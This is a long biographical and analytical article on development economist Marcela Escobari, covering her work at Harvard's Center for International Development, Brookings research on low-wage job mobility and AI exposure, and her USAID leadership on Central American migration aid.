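# Marcela Escobari: her career at Harvard, Brookings, USAID and the White House

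## Education, early career and Harvard's Center for International Development

Marcela Escobari is a Bolivian-American specialist in economic development. She is a vice president of the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, and directs its Global Economy and Development program. Earlier she ran a research center at Harvard, twice headed the Latin America bureau of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and coordinated regional migration policy in the Biden White House. Most of the dates below come from two Brookings documents, her CV (*Hon. Marcela Escobari*) and her staff profile (*Marcela Escobari*).

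| Years | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | BA in economics | Swarthmore College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania |
| 1996–1998 | Financial analyst | J.P. Morgan, a New York investment bank |
| 1999–2001 | Master's degree | Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government |
| 2001–2007 | Director | OTF Group, a strategy consultancy |
| 2007–2016 | Executive director | Center for International Development (CID), a research center at the Kennedy School |
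| 2016–2017 | Assistant administrator, Latin America and the Caribbean | USAID, the main US foreign aid agency until the government dismantled it in 2025 |
| 2017–2018 | Senior adviser | Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, the card company's research and philanthropy arm |
| 2018–2022 | Senior fellow | Brookings |
| 2022–2024 | Assistant administrator, second term | USAID |
| 2024–2025 | Special assistant to the president | National Security Council, the White House foreign policy staff |
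| 2025 on | Senior fellow, later vice president | Brookings |

### Training and consulting

Escobari grew up in Bolivia, where both her parents were doctors. While at Harvard, she told BNID, a Boston network of development professionals, that families kept returning to her father's public intensive care unit because they could not afford simple medicines (*International Development with CID*). As an undergraduate, she returned to Bolivia to intern with indigenous communities. She said in Swarthmore College's *Being the Change* that the inefficiency of the nonprofits she met there shocked her, so she started on Wall Street to learn how markets and well-run organizations worked. At J.P. Morgan, she analyzed mergers and acquisitions in consumer products, telecommunications and financial services.

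She then earned a Master of Public Policy at the Kennedy School. Her CV and Harvard's announcements list that degree, and the title page of her final project, from April 2001, lists its three authors as candidates for it. Her Brookings profile mistakenly lists a Master in Public Administration.

CID was already a client for that project, along with MIT's Media Laboratory. The two were sponsoring a plan to bring the internet to about a thousand Indian villages, starting with some 50 connections around Madurai in the south. In *Assessing Network Applications for Economic Development*, Aral, Escobari and Nishina (2001) designed surveys to measure the plan's effects and judged six possible uses for a village internet kiosk. They thought posting daily market prices might achieve little unless prices differed enough from place to place. A bulletin board for day labor looked better, because most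 laborers had no regular employer and villagers seemed willing to pay for a service that found them work. They doubted that computers could do much for the weak state clinics and suggested going through community centers.

The project won the prize for the best of its kind in her graduating class, according to her CV. The plan was less successful in practice. *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (2008) followed up to 100 of the internet kiosks in more than 50 villages and found sustainability failures, but also real, localized benefits. Aral and colleagues had warned that the kiosks' survival would depend partly on whether villagers would pay.

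From 2001 to 2007 Escobari was a consultant, first at the strategy firm Monitor and then at its spin-off, OTF Group. She advised tourism businesses in Colombia, manufacturers in the Dominican Republic, coffee producers in Rwanda and musicians in Jamaica on how to earn more from exports. By the end she led the firm's Americas region and sat on its executive committee, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2015).

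Escobari edited *In the River They Swim* (2009), a collection of 29 essays, with three others, including Michael Fairbanks, a co-founder of OTF Group, according to the bookseller Powell's. The contributors argue from their own experience that development policy should focus more on creating wealth through enterprise than on programs to reduce poverty. Escobari wrote the chapters on Jamaica's music industry and Mexico's competitiveness. Raymond Hopkins, a political scientist who reviewed the book in Swarthmore College's *Enterprise Solutions in the Developing World*, agreed that context and leadership matter but found the approach "engaging but often unpersuasive", with few policy options. His criticism of the method seems justified, because consultants' stories about their own clients cannot show how those clients would have done without them. The research Escobari later promoted at Harvard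 started instead from trade statistics for the whole world.

### What she took over in 2007

CID had nearly closed twice before she arrived. The economist Jeffrey Sachs founded it in 1998 and left for Columbia University in 2002, taking several projects with him. *CID Starts Over in Wake of Sachs' Departure*, Gellis's article in The Harvard Crimson, reported that four of 23 projects remained and that the center faced a $2 million deficit, more than half of it due to his departure. A university official told Gellis that Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, wanted "a real executive director to keep the center from overspending." Sachs called the official's account of the finances wholly inaccurate. The Crimson's *Director Named For CID* (2005) reported that the center was still short of money and within two years of closing when Summers's office promised it about $500,000 and the Kennedy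 School made Ricardo Hausmann its director. Hausmann was a former Venezuelan planning minister and former chief economist of the Inter-American Development Bank.

Hausmann held that post for 14 years, according to Harvard Kennedy School, including all of Escobari's time at the center. The professors set the research agenda and did the research. As executive director, Escobari was responsible for strategy, the budget and staff, and represented the center publicly. In her CV, she describes cutting more than 20 projects down to three programs. Hausmann's Growth Lab studied which industries a country could develop next, Evidence for Policy Design tested public policies with governments, and Building State Capability helped governments carry policies out. She also started a yearly forum and courses for executives.

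The center's academics clearly deserve the credit for some of its best results. The economist Rohini Pande led a pilot in the Indian state of Gujarat that prompted the authorities there to reform how they audit polluting factories, and BNID reported that industrial pollution fell afterwards. Escobari could influence how many such projects the center supported and who heard about them.

After Sachs left, a faculty committee wanted CID to stick to research and not advise governments, but under Hausmann and Escobari it went back to working closely with them.

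### Economic complexity, step by step

CID became known for a theory that uses a country's exports to estimate what the country knows how to do. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) compares a country to a child's bucket of Lego and its products to the models the child builds. The pieces stand for capabilities that a country cannot simply import, such as particular skills, regulation and infrastructure. Nobody can look into the bucket, but the pieces in it can be inferred from the models.

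The calculation begins with revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a test of whether a country exports more of a product than one would expect:

$$RCA_{cp}=\frac{x_{cp}\,/\sum_{p}x_{cp}}{\sum_{c}x_{cp}\,/\sum_{c}\sum_{p}x_{cp}}$$

Here $x_{cp}$ is the value of product $p$ that country $c$ exports. The numerator is the product's share of the country's exports, and the denominator is the product's share of world trade. If coffee makes up 10% of a country's exports and 2% of world trade, the country's RCA in coffee is 10/2 = 5. If electric motors make up 1% of the same country's exports and 4% of world trade, its RCA in motors is 0.25. Hidalgo and Hausmann treat a country as a significant exporter of a product when its RCA is 1 or more, so this country is a significant exporter of coffee but not of motors.

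Hidalgo and Hausmann then calculate each country's diversity, which is the number of products in which it passes the test, and each product's ubiquity, which is the number of countries that pass the test for it. Diversity alone can be misleading. Malaysia and Pakistan each passed in 104 products, but on average 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's, so Malaysia was making things that fewer other countries could make. They repeat this averaging back and forth between countries and products, adding more information about who else sells the same goods each time, to produce a measure of complexity.

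The measure correlates with income, and countries that were poorer than their complexity would suggest tended to grow faster between 1985 and 2005. Hidalgo (2022) points out in *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* that in 1973 Peru had twice South Korea's income per person and about four times its capital per worker, yet South Korea's economy was already far more complex. These correlations do not establish that complexity causes growth.

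For a government the more practical question is which products lie within reach. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, answer it with a measure of proximity between any two products $i$ and $j$:

$$\varphi_{ij}=\min\{P(i\mid j),\;P(j\mid i)\}$$

$P(i\mid j)$ is the share of countries with a comparative advantage in $j$ that also have one in $i$. Suppose 20 countries have an advantage in shirts, 10 in trousers and 8 in both. Then 8 of the 10 trouser exporters also export shirts (0.8), but only 8 of the 20 shirt exporters also export trousers (0.4). The proximity is the lower figure, 0.4. Otherwise, a product that only one country exports would seem closely related to everything else that country sells.

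Proximities then combine into what Hidalgo and colleagues call density, which is how much of a product's neighborhood a country already occupies. Say the invented country has an advantage in coffee and shirts only, and is considering trousers or motors. The proximities in this small made-up world are:

| Candidate | Coffee | Shirts | Trousers | Motors | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
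| Motors | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |

A candidate product's density is the sum of its proximities to the products the country already has, divided by the sum of all the proximities in its row. Density is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71, for trousers and 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, for motors, so the country could move into trousers more easily.

In real data on 775 products, 79% had higher density in the countries that moved into them than in those that did not. Machinery, metal products and chemicals formed a tightly linked core, while Latin America's mining, farm and garment products were toward the edge. But the odds of moving into a new product were modest everywhere. A country's chance of doing so within five years was about 15% when the closest product it already exported was at proximity 0.8, and almost nil at 0.1.

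### The Atlas and the regional maps

The *Atlas of Economic Complexity*, first a book and then a free website, gave ministries these calculations, which few could do themselves. Hidalgo traces the chart that officials have used most since then to the 2011 edition. It shows each product as a dot. Products closer to what the country already makes are further right, and more complex products are higher up, so the attractive targets are toward the top right. When BNID interviewed Escobari, the site covered 128 countries and half a century of trade. Escobari reports more than a million unique views in her CV.

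According to BNID's interview, the theory was Hausmann's. He, the physicist César Hidalgo and others wrote the 2007 and 2009 papers, and Escobari's name is not on them. According to her CV, her contribution was to turn theory and government data into tools that people could use. Her clearest example is three regional mapping projects, made with the governments of Colombia, Mexico and Peru. National totals hide differences between regions, and the same formulas work for regions as for countries. The aim was to guide investment, though neither her CV nor the interview mentions an investment that followed. She later applied the approach to US cities at Brookings.

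In a poor economy the nearest products are usually simple ones, so a government that uses such maps to pick industries and always chooses the closest product may lock the country into low-value work. The invented coffee and shirt exporter would move into trousers and might never make motors. Most attempts fail even when the new product is close to existing ones, so a map can also give false confidence in a bad choice.

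Hidalgo, a founder of the field, accepts most of this. He replies that officials should read the scores the way a doctor reads a risk score for heart disease, as a sum of many unknown factors that helps with planning but can't be manipulated directly. He also cites 2018 modeling by Alshamsi and colleagues, in which always choosing the closest product was a slower way to diversify than including some longer jumps. A hard jump can be worthwhile if it brings a country close to many new products. On this view, officials can still use the maps to narrow a list of candidates but not to pick the winner, and how to make a long jump succeed remains largely an open question.

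Governments have taken up the idea regardless. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) notes that economic complexity is the first mission of Malaysia's current industrial plan and that Mario Draghi used it in his report on European competitiveness. These examples are good evidence of demand for the method, but they don't yet show that the industries it identified did better.

### How much the center grew

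By the time President Obama nominated Escobari to USAID in December 2015, CID had grown much larger, though sources differ on how much. According to her CV, it grew from 3 to 80 staff and fellows, and its budget rose from $2 million to $10 million a year. Swarthmore College put the staff at 70 and also reported a fivefold budget increase, while her Brookings profile says the budget quadrupled. Staff figures from her last years at the center are lower. BNID reported more than 65 staff and fellows, and Harvard Kennedy School reported more than 60 when it announced her nomination.

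The same announcement mentions 80 affiliated faculty, while her CV lists 50 faculty and 80 staff and fellows, so the two numbers may have been mixed up. When the Senate confirmed her in May 2016, Harvard Kennedy School wrote that the center had tripled in size. That cannot refer to a headcount that began at three, and the school did not explain what it had measured. The safest reading is that CID grew from three people to somewhat over 60, with four or five times the money.

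She deserves a good part of the credit for the center's growth. Her job was to raise money and hire people, and her CV reports that she brought in more than $20 million from new sources. Hausmann praised her for "expanding CID's reach." But the center had run 23 projects under Sachs before shrinking to its low point of three people and $2 million, so some of the growth was recovery. Hausmann's reputation and the appeal of the research must also have made the fundraising easier, though nobody can say by how much.

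Her CV also lists CID among the "Top Five International Think Tanks in the World" in a University of Pennsylvania ranking, but the category was narrower. BNID reported that CID placed in the top five for international development in the university's 2014 index. The index was based on nominations and votes from think-tank staff, academics, journalists and donors, so it measured a center's reputation in the field, not whether its advice had made countries richer.

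## Brookings research on low-wage work and job transitions

After her first USAID term, Escobari spent 2017 and 2018 as a senior adviser to the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. She then joined Brookings as a senior fellow and founded Workforce of the Future, a research initiative on American jobs and workers. Escobari is the first author of its three main reports, and the Brookings analyst Ian Seyal is the second. Her CV appears to swap the remaining co-authors of the first two, so the names below come from the title pages.

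Mastercard's center helped pay for all three reports. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also helped fund the second, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation the third. Her former employer was therefore her most frequent funder, though the conclusions don't obviously favor a card company.

### From countries to cities

*Growing Cities that Work for All* (2019), the first report by Escobari, Seyal, José Morales-Arilla and Chad Shearer, applied the economic complexity methods she had promoted at Harvard to US metropolitan areas. Cities don't have export statistics like a country's, so the team looked at which industries each city already had. They then judged new industries, much as the Atlas chart does for countries, on feasibility (how well an industry fits what the city can already do) and strategic gain (how much it would help the city grow and diversify later). For Boise, Idaho, one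 of four case studies, the candidates included software publishing and beverage manufacturing.

The team found that a city's complexity predicted its growth. It advised mayors to spend on skills and infrastructure instead of competing for companies with tax breaks. The advice is sensible but, as with countries, the correlation doesn't show that complexity causes growth. The initiative later put the results into an online tool for local officials, *A Roadmap for Growing Good Jobs*, according to Brookings' *3 ways cities can redefine their economic trajectories*.

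Seven months later, Escobari's team found that many large cities with complex industries also had a high share of low-wage workers, which gave reason to doubt that such industries would be enough. Banks and technology companies create demand for restaurants and shops, and they also drive up the cost of living. From then on, Escobari's research focused less on which industries a city should attract and more on which jobs its workers could move into next.

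### Who earns low wages

*Realism About Reskilling* (Escobari, Seyal and Meaney, 2019) defines low-wage workers as those who earn less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage of men who work full-time all year, adjusted for the local cost of living. The threshold was $12.54 an hour in Beckley, West Virginia, and $20.02 in San Jose, California. By this definition, 53 million Americans, or 44% of workers aged 18 to 64, earned low wages. Their median pay was $10.22 an hour.

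The count of 53 million low-wage workers depends heavily on the threshold, which is based on men's pay. Women's lower wages therefore add to the count without lowering the threshold. That is a reasonable choice for a study of inequality, but not all 53 million are poor, and a threshold based on the median wage of all workers would produce a smaller number.

The team then studied workers who changed occupation. Those leaving the lowest-paid occupations, which pay $10 to $15 an hour, had a 52% chance of moving to another occupation in the same bracket. Among those leaving the best-paid occupations, 51% stayed in the top bracket. The brackets are wide and based on each occupation's median wage, not on what individuals earned. A move from an $11 occupation to a $14 one raises the median wage by 27% but still counts as staying in the same bracket. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but some of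 the 52% may still have moved to better-paid occupations.

To compare occupations, the team built a mobility index. It asks whether people leaving an occupation do better or worse than people leaving other occupations with similar pay. The later report sets it out as a simple regression, which in outline is:

$$\text{destination wage}_a=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{starting wage}_a)+\mu_a$$

The first two terms on the right give the destination wage predicted from the starting wage of occupation $a$. The remainder, $\mu_a$, is the index. If people leaving $12 occupations typically go to ones that pay $15, a $12 occupation whose leavers go to $18 jobs has a positive score, and one whose leavers go to $13 jobs has a negative score. Telemarketers moved to much better-paid jobs than their starting pay would predict.

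Escobari and her co-authors were skeptical that retraining alone could help people move up. They noted that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, had left older participants with lower earnings than similar workers who did not take part. They also cited a study in which only 37% of people in federal job programs were working, four years later, in the field they had trained for. They wanted programs to combine teaching with career advice and help with childcare, money and confidence, and they wanted employers to offer better jobs. They expected reskilling to become more necessary but wrote that it would "never be enough without broader structural changes."

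### A map of job moves

*Moving Up* (Escobari, Seyal and Daboín Contreras, 2021) is the most ambitious of the three reports. It uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of nearly 70,000 households. Escobari and her coauthors matched people's answers from one month to the next between 2003 and 2019 and found about 228,000 moves among 428 occupations. They left out students in higher education, the self-employed, and anyone who had been unemployed between jobs. To follow careers over longer periods, they used resumes collected by the data company Burning Glass Technologies.

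The survey data don't show a worker's pay before and after a move, so the team again used the median wage of each occupation. A move counts as upward if it leads to a bigger raise than the average move from the same starting wage. Retail salespeople and personal care aides both had a median wage of $12 an hour, and the average move from a $12 occupation added $3. An upward move therefore has to reach at least $15:

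| Move | New median wage | Upward? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson to stock clerk | $13 | No |
| Retail salesperson to customer service representative | $17 | Yes |
| Personal care aide to childcare worker | $12 | No |
| Personal care aide to practical nurse | $23 | Yes |

When retail salespeople switched occupation, 65% of their moves were upward, compared with 33% for care aides. This measure is useful for comparing groups of workers, but it can't show whether mobility in the whole country is high or low, because about half of all moves will beat the average whether the economy is strong or weak. The report's opening claim of a "mobility crisis" therefore has to rest on other research.

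The team then turned the moves into a network. The strength of the link between occupations $a$ and $b$ is:

$$\text{link}_{ab}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{ab}}{t_a}+\frac{t_{ba}}{t_b}\right)$$

Here $t_{ab}$ is the number of moves from $a$ to $b$, and $t_a$ is the number of all moves out of $a$. Suppose 20 of 100 barbers who switch become hairdressers, and 30 of 600 hairdressers who switch become barbers. The shares are 0.20 and 0.05, so the link is 0.125. Using shares keeps large occupations from dominating the map.

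After removing weak links, the team ran an algorithm that starts with each occupation in its own group and regroups them as long as this puts more of the links inside groups than chance would. It found 25 clusters. The team then merged small neighboring clusters with similar jobs to get 15, so the final number partly reflects their judgment.

On average, 3.1% of moves out of an occupation went to each linked occupation in its own cluster, and 0.8% went to each linked occupation outside it. For the government's standard occupational groups, the figures are 2.9% and 0.9%. The new clusters are a modest improvement, and some improvement was to be expected because the algorithm fitted them to these data.

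Five of the clusters combined low pay with poor chances of moving up. The authors call them sandpits:

| Sandpit cluster | Workers (millions) | Median hourly wage | Upward share of moves | Share in low-wage occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and customer service | 11.9 | $12 | 34% | 97% |
| Cleaning services | 4.8 | $14 | 40% | 84% |
| Personal appearance | 0.8 | $15 | 38% | 73% |
| Transportation and production | 15.8 | $16 | 40% | 59% |
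| Assemblers and machine operators | 4.3 | $18 | 39% | 57% |

In technology and engineering, by contrast, the median wage was $43 and 71% of moves were upward. Cleaners who moved up almost always had to leave their cluster.

Escobari and colleagues overstate their case when they describe all 37.5 million workers in the sandpits as trapped. About a quarter work in occupations that pay more than the report's low-wage line of $17.26 an hour. The researchers also point out that many people in food service are students who will move on, and only about 40% of the workers in that cluster are over 30.

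### How many workers get out

The report's best-known finding is that only 43% of workers in low-wage occupations leave low-wage work within ten years. This figure comes from resume data on a narrower group, workers in 31 occupations where at least 90% earn under $20 an hour. Of these workers, 13% had left low-wage work after one year, 27% after three and 35% after five.

The report also states that the chance of escape halves every four years and falls to 1% by year ten. These claims are inconsistent with the 43% figure. If the chance halved every four years and reached 1% in year ten, it would have started below 5%, and only about 22% of workers would have escaped within ten years. The chart shows a much higher chance at the start and a much faster fall, roughly by half in the first two or three years. The 43% figure matches the chart, and the statement that the chance halves every four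 years is wrong.

The falling rate at which workers leave low-wage work seems to suggest that staying makes it harder to leave, but the rate could also fall because the people most likely to leave go first. If a third of workers had a 40% chance of leaving each year and the rest had no chance at all, the share of remaining workers who leave would be 13% in the first year, 9% in the second and 6% in the third, even though nobody's prospects changed. That is very close to the pattern in the resumes. Early help could prevent people from getting stuck if staying does make it harder to leave, but if workers' chances differ from the beginning, it would matter more to find out who has no way out. The authors acknowledge that timing needs more research.

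The true share who leave low-wage work may also be lower than 43%. The researchers warn that people who post resumes online tend to be more upwardly mobile. The researchers also excluded resumes that showed no job change. They reweighted the sample to resemble the government survey, which helps but can't fully correct for these biases.

### From past moves to advice

Escobari wanted people to use the map of job transitions. The initiative's free online tool, Mobility Pathways, shows common moves into and out of 441 occupations in 382 metropolitan areas. Its suggestions include a move from retail salesperson to stock clerk, which is realistic but not upward by the report's definition.

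When many workers move from one job to another, that is good evidence that some people can make the move, but weaker evidence that a particular worker can, because the data leave out people who applied and failed. White practical nurses, for instance, became registered nurses at a rate 20 percentage points higher than Black practical nurses and 17 points higher than Hispanic ones. Longer routes are even less certain. *Realism About Reskilling* suggests that a shop worker may be two moves away from running computer networks, but its charts of two-step careers combine moves made by different people. The salespeople who became office clerks may differ from the office clerks who went on to computer jobs.

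The team tried the approach in Texas during the pandemic, when the state's Higher Education Coordinating Board wanted to use some of the more than $118 million in emergency higher education money to fund courses that led to good jobs. Escobari and colleagues built a tool that scored occupations in each of 28 regions by pay, prospects, demand and how easily they could take in the newly unemployed. Around San Antonio, it identified customer support and logistics as options for people who had lost jobs in food service and sales. This was more informative than the short-term local demand figures that most colleges had relied on. But the scores for taking in the unemployed were based on job changes by people who had never been out of work, and the report cites an estimate that laid-off workers earn 13% less in their next job. The report came out too early to show how the students fared.

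Training may not be enough to put someone on one of these pathways. Workers' education, experience, sex and race explained only about a third of the differences in mobility between occupations. The authors think the occupations themselves probably account for the rest, but ambition, contacts, health and luck could equally play a part. If retail salespeople do well partly because some of them are graduates between jobs, a care aide who moves into retail won't gain the same prospects.

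Randomized trials are the right way to settle this. *Moving Up* cites one, a federal evaluation of nine programs that combine training with other support, which had encouraging early results for enrollment, credentials and earnings. The report also repeats Google's claim that 80% of people who finish its online IT certificate move up. That figure has no comparison group and leaves out everyone who quit, and Google's philanthropic arm helped fund the research.

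Escobari's team worked with the Rockefeller Foundation and the Leadership Now Project on a set of job-quality measures for employers. Companies would track what share of their workers earn a living wage, how many openings require a degree, and who gets promoted, with results broken down by pay level and demographic group. They would also check how many jobs that don't require a degree go to people without one. The measures were for internal use, partly because managers can make public figures look better than the jobs are. The measures seem well chosen, but the report gives no results from companies that had used them.

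### Automation and AI

All three reports appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and their view of automation was typical of the time. In 2019, Escobari and colleagues expected software to eliminate routine work in call centers and legal offices. They hoped it would also free people from "soul-crushing tasks" if companies invested in retraining. *Realism About Reskilling* warned that the lowest-paid occupations were generally the most exposed. It suggested training more software engineers and business specialists and fewer secretaries and office clerks. In *Moving Up*, factory work was the cluster most at risk. Government projections showed assemblers and machine operators losing up to 301,000 jobs by 2029, or 7% of the total.

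*Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024) found that generative AI, unlike earlier automation, was likely to disrupt cognitive work in middle- and higher-paid professions. More than 30% of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks affected.

The closest comparison with Escobari's work is *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026), also published by Brookings. It covers more than 70 million workers without four-year degrees and identifies "Gateway" occupations, which people pass through on the way from low-paid to well-paid work. *Moving Up* called similar jobs steppingstones and warned that they were shrinking as a share of employment. Heck and colleagues measure exposure to AI using Anthropic's estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI can do or assist with,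 which are based partly on how people use its model Claude. Nearly 11 million of the workers they study are in Gateway jobs with high exposure, many of them clerical. Almost half of the pathways from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are also highly exposed.

Several of the routes that Escobari's team recommended include jobs that are exposed to AI. Customer service, which was an upward move for retail salespeople in 2021 and a suggested destination in San Antonio, is the main example of a Gateway job that AI could disrupt. *Moving Up* also presented bookkeeping as a promising way for Hispanic workers to become accountants and then financial managers, and both of those occupations are now listed as highly exposed. The warning about office clerks has held up much better than these recommendations.

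A job with high exposure to AI won't necessarily disappear. Heck and colleagues think AI could help people learn faster in some occupations, including computer support, which *Moving Up* identified as a good way into technology for low-wage workers. Their figures show where pathways might break, but don't measure whether any have. Still, a map of job moves made between 2003 and 2019 is now a risky basis for choosing a course, and anyone using one should check each step against current hiring.

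Escobari argued that technology can hurt even workers who keep their jobs, because it can eliminate the jobs they would have moved to next. This idea has held up better than her list of promising jobs. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) makes the same argument about robots. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Heck (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in July that the debate about AI still paid far too little attention to this effect. Escobari left Brookings for USAID in 2022, and the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who had reviewed *Moving Up*, later led the initiative.

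## Two terms leading USAID's Latin America bureau

Escobari has twice been USAID's assistant administrator for Latin America and the Caribbean, first under President Obama and then under President Biden. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the bureau had 13 country missions, three regional missions and a budget of about $900 million a year in 2016. In her Brookings CV, she lists 17 missions and more than 900 staff for each term, with a budget of over $1 billion a year in the first and over $1.4 billion a year in the second.

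Congress set the budget and attached conditions to it, the secretary of state gave USAID its foreign policy direction, and a separate bureau handled disaster relief. So Escobari could mainly influence how the missions designed projects, whom they hired and funded, and what Congress and other governments agreed to do.

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination reached the Senate | December 7, 2015 | April 22, 2021 |
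| Confirmation hearing | February 11, 2016 | July 28, 2021 |
| Senate confirmed her | May 17, 2016 | December 17, 2021 |
| In office | May 2016 to January 2017 | January 2022 to April 2024 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointments to Full-Time Positions in Independent and Other Agencies* gives the Senate dates for her first term. For the second, the White House's *Nominations Submitted to the Senate* (2021) gives the nomination date and the Congressional Record (2021) gives the confirmation date. The Senate took 162 days to confirm her the first time and 239 the second, when it approved her and seven other nominees together without a roll call. Three Republicans, Marco Rubio, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, stated in the Congressional Record that they would have voted no, but gave no reasons there.

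### Eight months under Obama

At her first hearing, Escobari told senators that poverty has no single remedy, that policy should follow evidence, and that growth requires businesses, governments and civil society to work together. Her example in *Statement by Marcela X. Escobari* (2016) was a Rwandan coffee project she had worked on as a consultant. A USAID loan guarantee helped set up the first coffee washing station, and she said the ten-year effort tripled the incomes of some of the country's poorest coffee farmers. Throughout both terms, she returned to the idea that a little public money can bring in much more from others.

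Most of the new money was for Central America. Congress had roughly doubled aid to the region before she arrived, and much of her job was to get it spent. According to her CV, she worked with then-Vice President Biden to speed up the $750 million Alliance for Prosperity, got 70 new people into the field in two months, and pushed missions to measure jobs, crime and governance and to use more local organizations. Her eight months in the job were too short to find out whether the projects worked.

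The bureau prepared to support the peace accord that Colombia's government was concluding after 50 years of civil war. Escobari gave some results in *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Priorities for the Western Hemisphere* (2023), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee during her second term. USAID had worked in 112 of the 170 conflict-affected municipalities that the accord covers. Since 2015, it had also spent $44.6 million to attract other funds to neglected rural areas, and had brought in more than $1.8 billion, or about $41 for each dollar spent. The ratio is less impressive than it looks, because it includes Colombia's own public spending and doesn't show how much of the money would have come anyway. Escobari also said that the partnership had lasted through five US administrations.

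Hurricane Matthew struck Haiti in October 2016, which left her about three months to draw up a development plan for the recovery.

Escobari was early to respond to the crisis in Venezuela. In *Testimony of Marcela X. Escobari* (2021), she said that 300,000 people had fled the country by her first term and 5.6 million by the summer of 2021. According to her CV, she worked with USAID's disaster specialists to put Venezuela on a watch list and set out policy options. She also claims in the CV that this work led the House to pass a Venezuela aid bill in 2017, "approving the flow of funds for the refugee crisis." That overstates the vote's effect, because one chamber can't release money on its own.

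She kept working on Venezuela after she left government. In February 2019, as a Brookings fellow, she testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on the country's humanitarian crisis and US policy options. A month later, she and her Brookings colleague Michael O'Hanlon published an article in The National Interest calling for a new American plan.

### Does aid reduce migration?

Escobari told senators in 2016 that her parents had steered her toward the causes of poverty instead of its symptoms. The root causes approach applies the same thinking to migration. In its simplest version, aid reduces violence, and less violence means that fewer people leave. The effect of a dollar is therefore a product of two numbers:

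$$\frac{\text{migrants}}{\text{dollar}}=\frac{\text{homicides}}{\text{dollar}}\times\frac{\text{migrants}}{\text{homicide}}$$

The first term is the number of homicides avoided per dollar of aid, and the second is the number of departures avoided per homicide avoided. If either is close to zero, the aid won't reduce migration, however large the other is.

According to her CV, the bureau launched its first outside research project during her term, using data from the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Clemens, an economist at the Center for Global development, a Washington research institute, published the resulting paper, *Violence, Development and Migration Waves*, in 2017, after she had left. It covers all 178,825 apprehensions of unaccompanied children from El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras by US officers between 2011 and 2016. USAID helped pay for the study, and US Customs and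 Border Protection, a Homeland Security agency, supplied the records.

The records included each child's city of birth, so Clemens could match 90% of the children to one of 893 municipalities and compare apprehensions with local homicides. A simple comparison between places would be misleading, since a violent port and a quiet farming town differ in many other ways. He therefore looked at changes within each municipality:

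$$\dot c_{i,t}=\alpha+\sum_{k=0}^{3}\beta_k h_{i,t-k}+\phi_i+\chi_t+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The left side of the equation is the number of children from municipality $i$ apprehended in year $t$, per 100,000 residents. The right side includes the homicide rate $h$ for that year and the three before it. The term $\phi_i$ controls for permanent differences between municipalities, and $\chi_t$ controls for anything that affected the whole region in a given year, such as a change in US border policy. The sum of the four $\beta$ coefficients is the effect of a lasting rise in violence.

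That sum is 0.93, so one extra homicide a year, sustained for four years, led to nearly one extra child apprehended each year. Clemens then tried to make the result disappear by controlling for more:

| Also controlling for | Extra children apprehended a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.93 |
| Hidden trends that affect some places more than others | 0.58 |
| Anything that affected a whole department (province) in a given year | About 0.3 |
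| Earlier child migration from the same place | 0.62 |

The effect shrinks but remains in every test. Some shrinkage was inevitable because gang wars spread across municipal borders and the stricter controls remove part of the violence itself. The last row shows that about a third of the effect came from earlier migrants making it easier for others to follow, which helps explain why child migration kept rising when homicides did not.

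Over the full six years, one extra homicide a year led to 3.7 extra apprehensions. On these figures, a program that prevented ten homicides a year in one town for all six years would have meant 60 fewer deaths and about 37 fewer children apprehended at the border. The true number might be lower, since relatives already in the United States can still help children make the journey after the violence subsides. It might also be higher in the most dangerous places, where each homicide had three to four times the effect.

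*Violence, Development and Migration Waves* later appeared in the Journal of Urban Economics. It is good evidence for the second link in the chain, from violence to migration, at least for children traveling alone, but its data don't include adults or families. Clemens did not test the first link, from aid to violence. For that he cited a randomized trial of a US-funded program of street lighting, youth work and community policing, in which residents' reports of homicides in their neighborhoods fell by half. In her CV, Escobari describes the research as "connecting development programs on violence reduction to lower immigration," but it connected violence to migration, and the evidence that the programs reduced violence still came largely from that one trial.

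USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for foreign aid, offers further evidence for the first link. Between 2015 and 2017, homicide rates fell by 42% in El Salvador and 23% in Honduras, but by up to 66% and 78% in neighborhoods where US programs operated. This evidence is limited because the neighborhood figures are the best results. Agencies also chose these neighborhoods because they were unusually violent, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

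Clemens's results are less encouraging for aid that aims to raise incomes. Economic conditions mattered about as much as violence, but other things being equal, places with less poverty sent more children, probably because their families could afford smugglers. He concluded that development without lasting reductions in violence was unlikely to reduce the pressure to migrate. Yet when Escobari defended the approach to Congress in 2023, her main examples were farmers. One was Dionel, a Salvadoran whom the United States had deported. With USAID's help he began selling to a supermarket chain, and he now employs eight people. His story shows that a better income can persuade someone to stay, but another family might use the same money to migrate.

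Escobari credits the research with helping to win bipartisan support. Congress continued to fund aid to Central America, providing nearly $2.6 billion from fiscal year 2016 to mid-2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategy for Engagement in Central America* (2019). But in March 2019 the Trump administration suspended aid to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras until their governments agreed to help reduce migration, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The suspension lasted until June 2020, the aid news outlet Devex reported.

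### Migration in the second term

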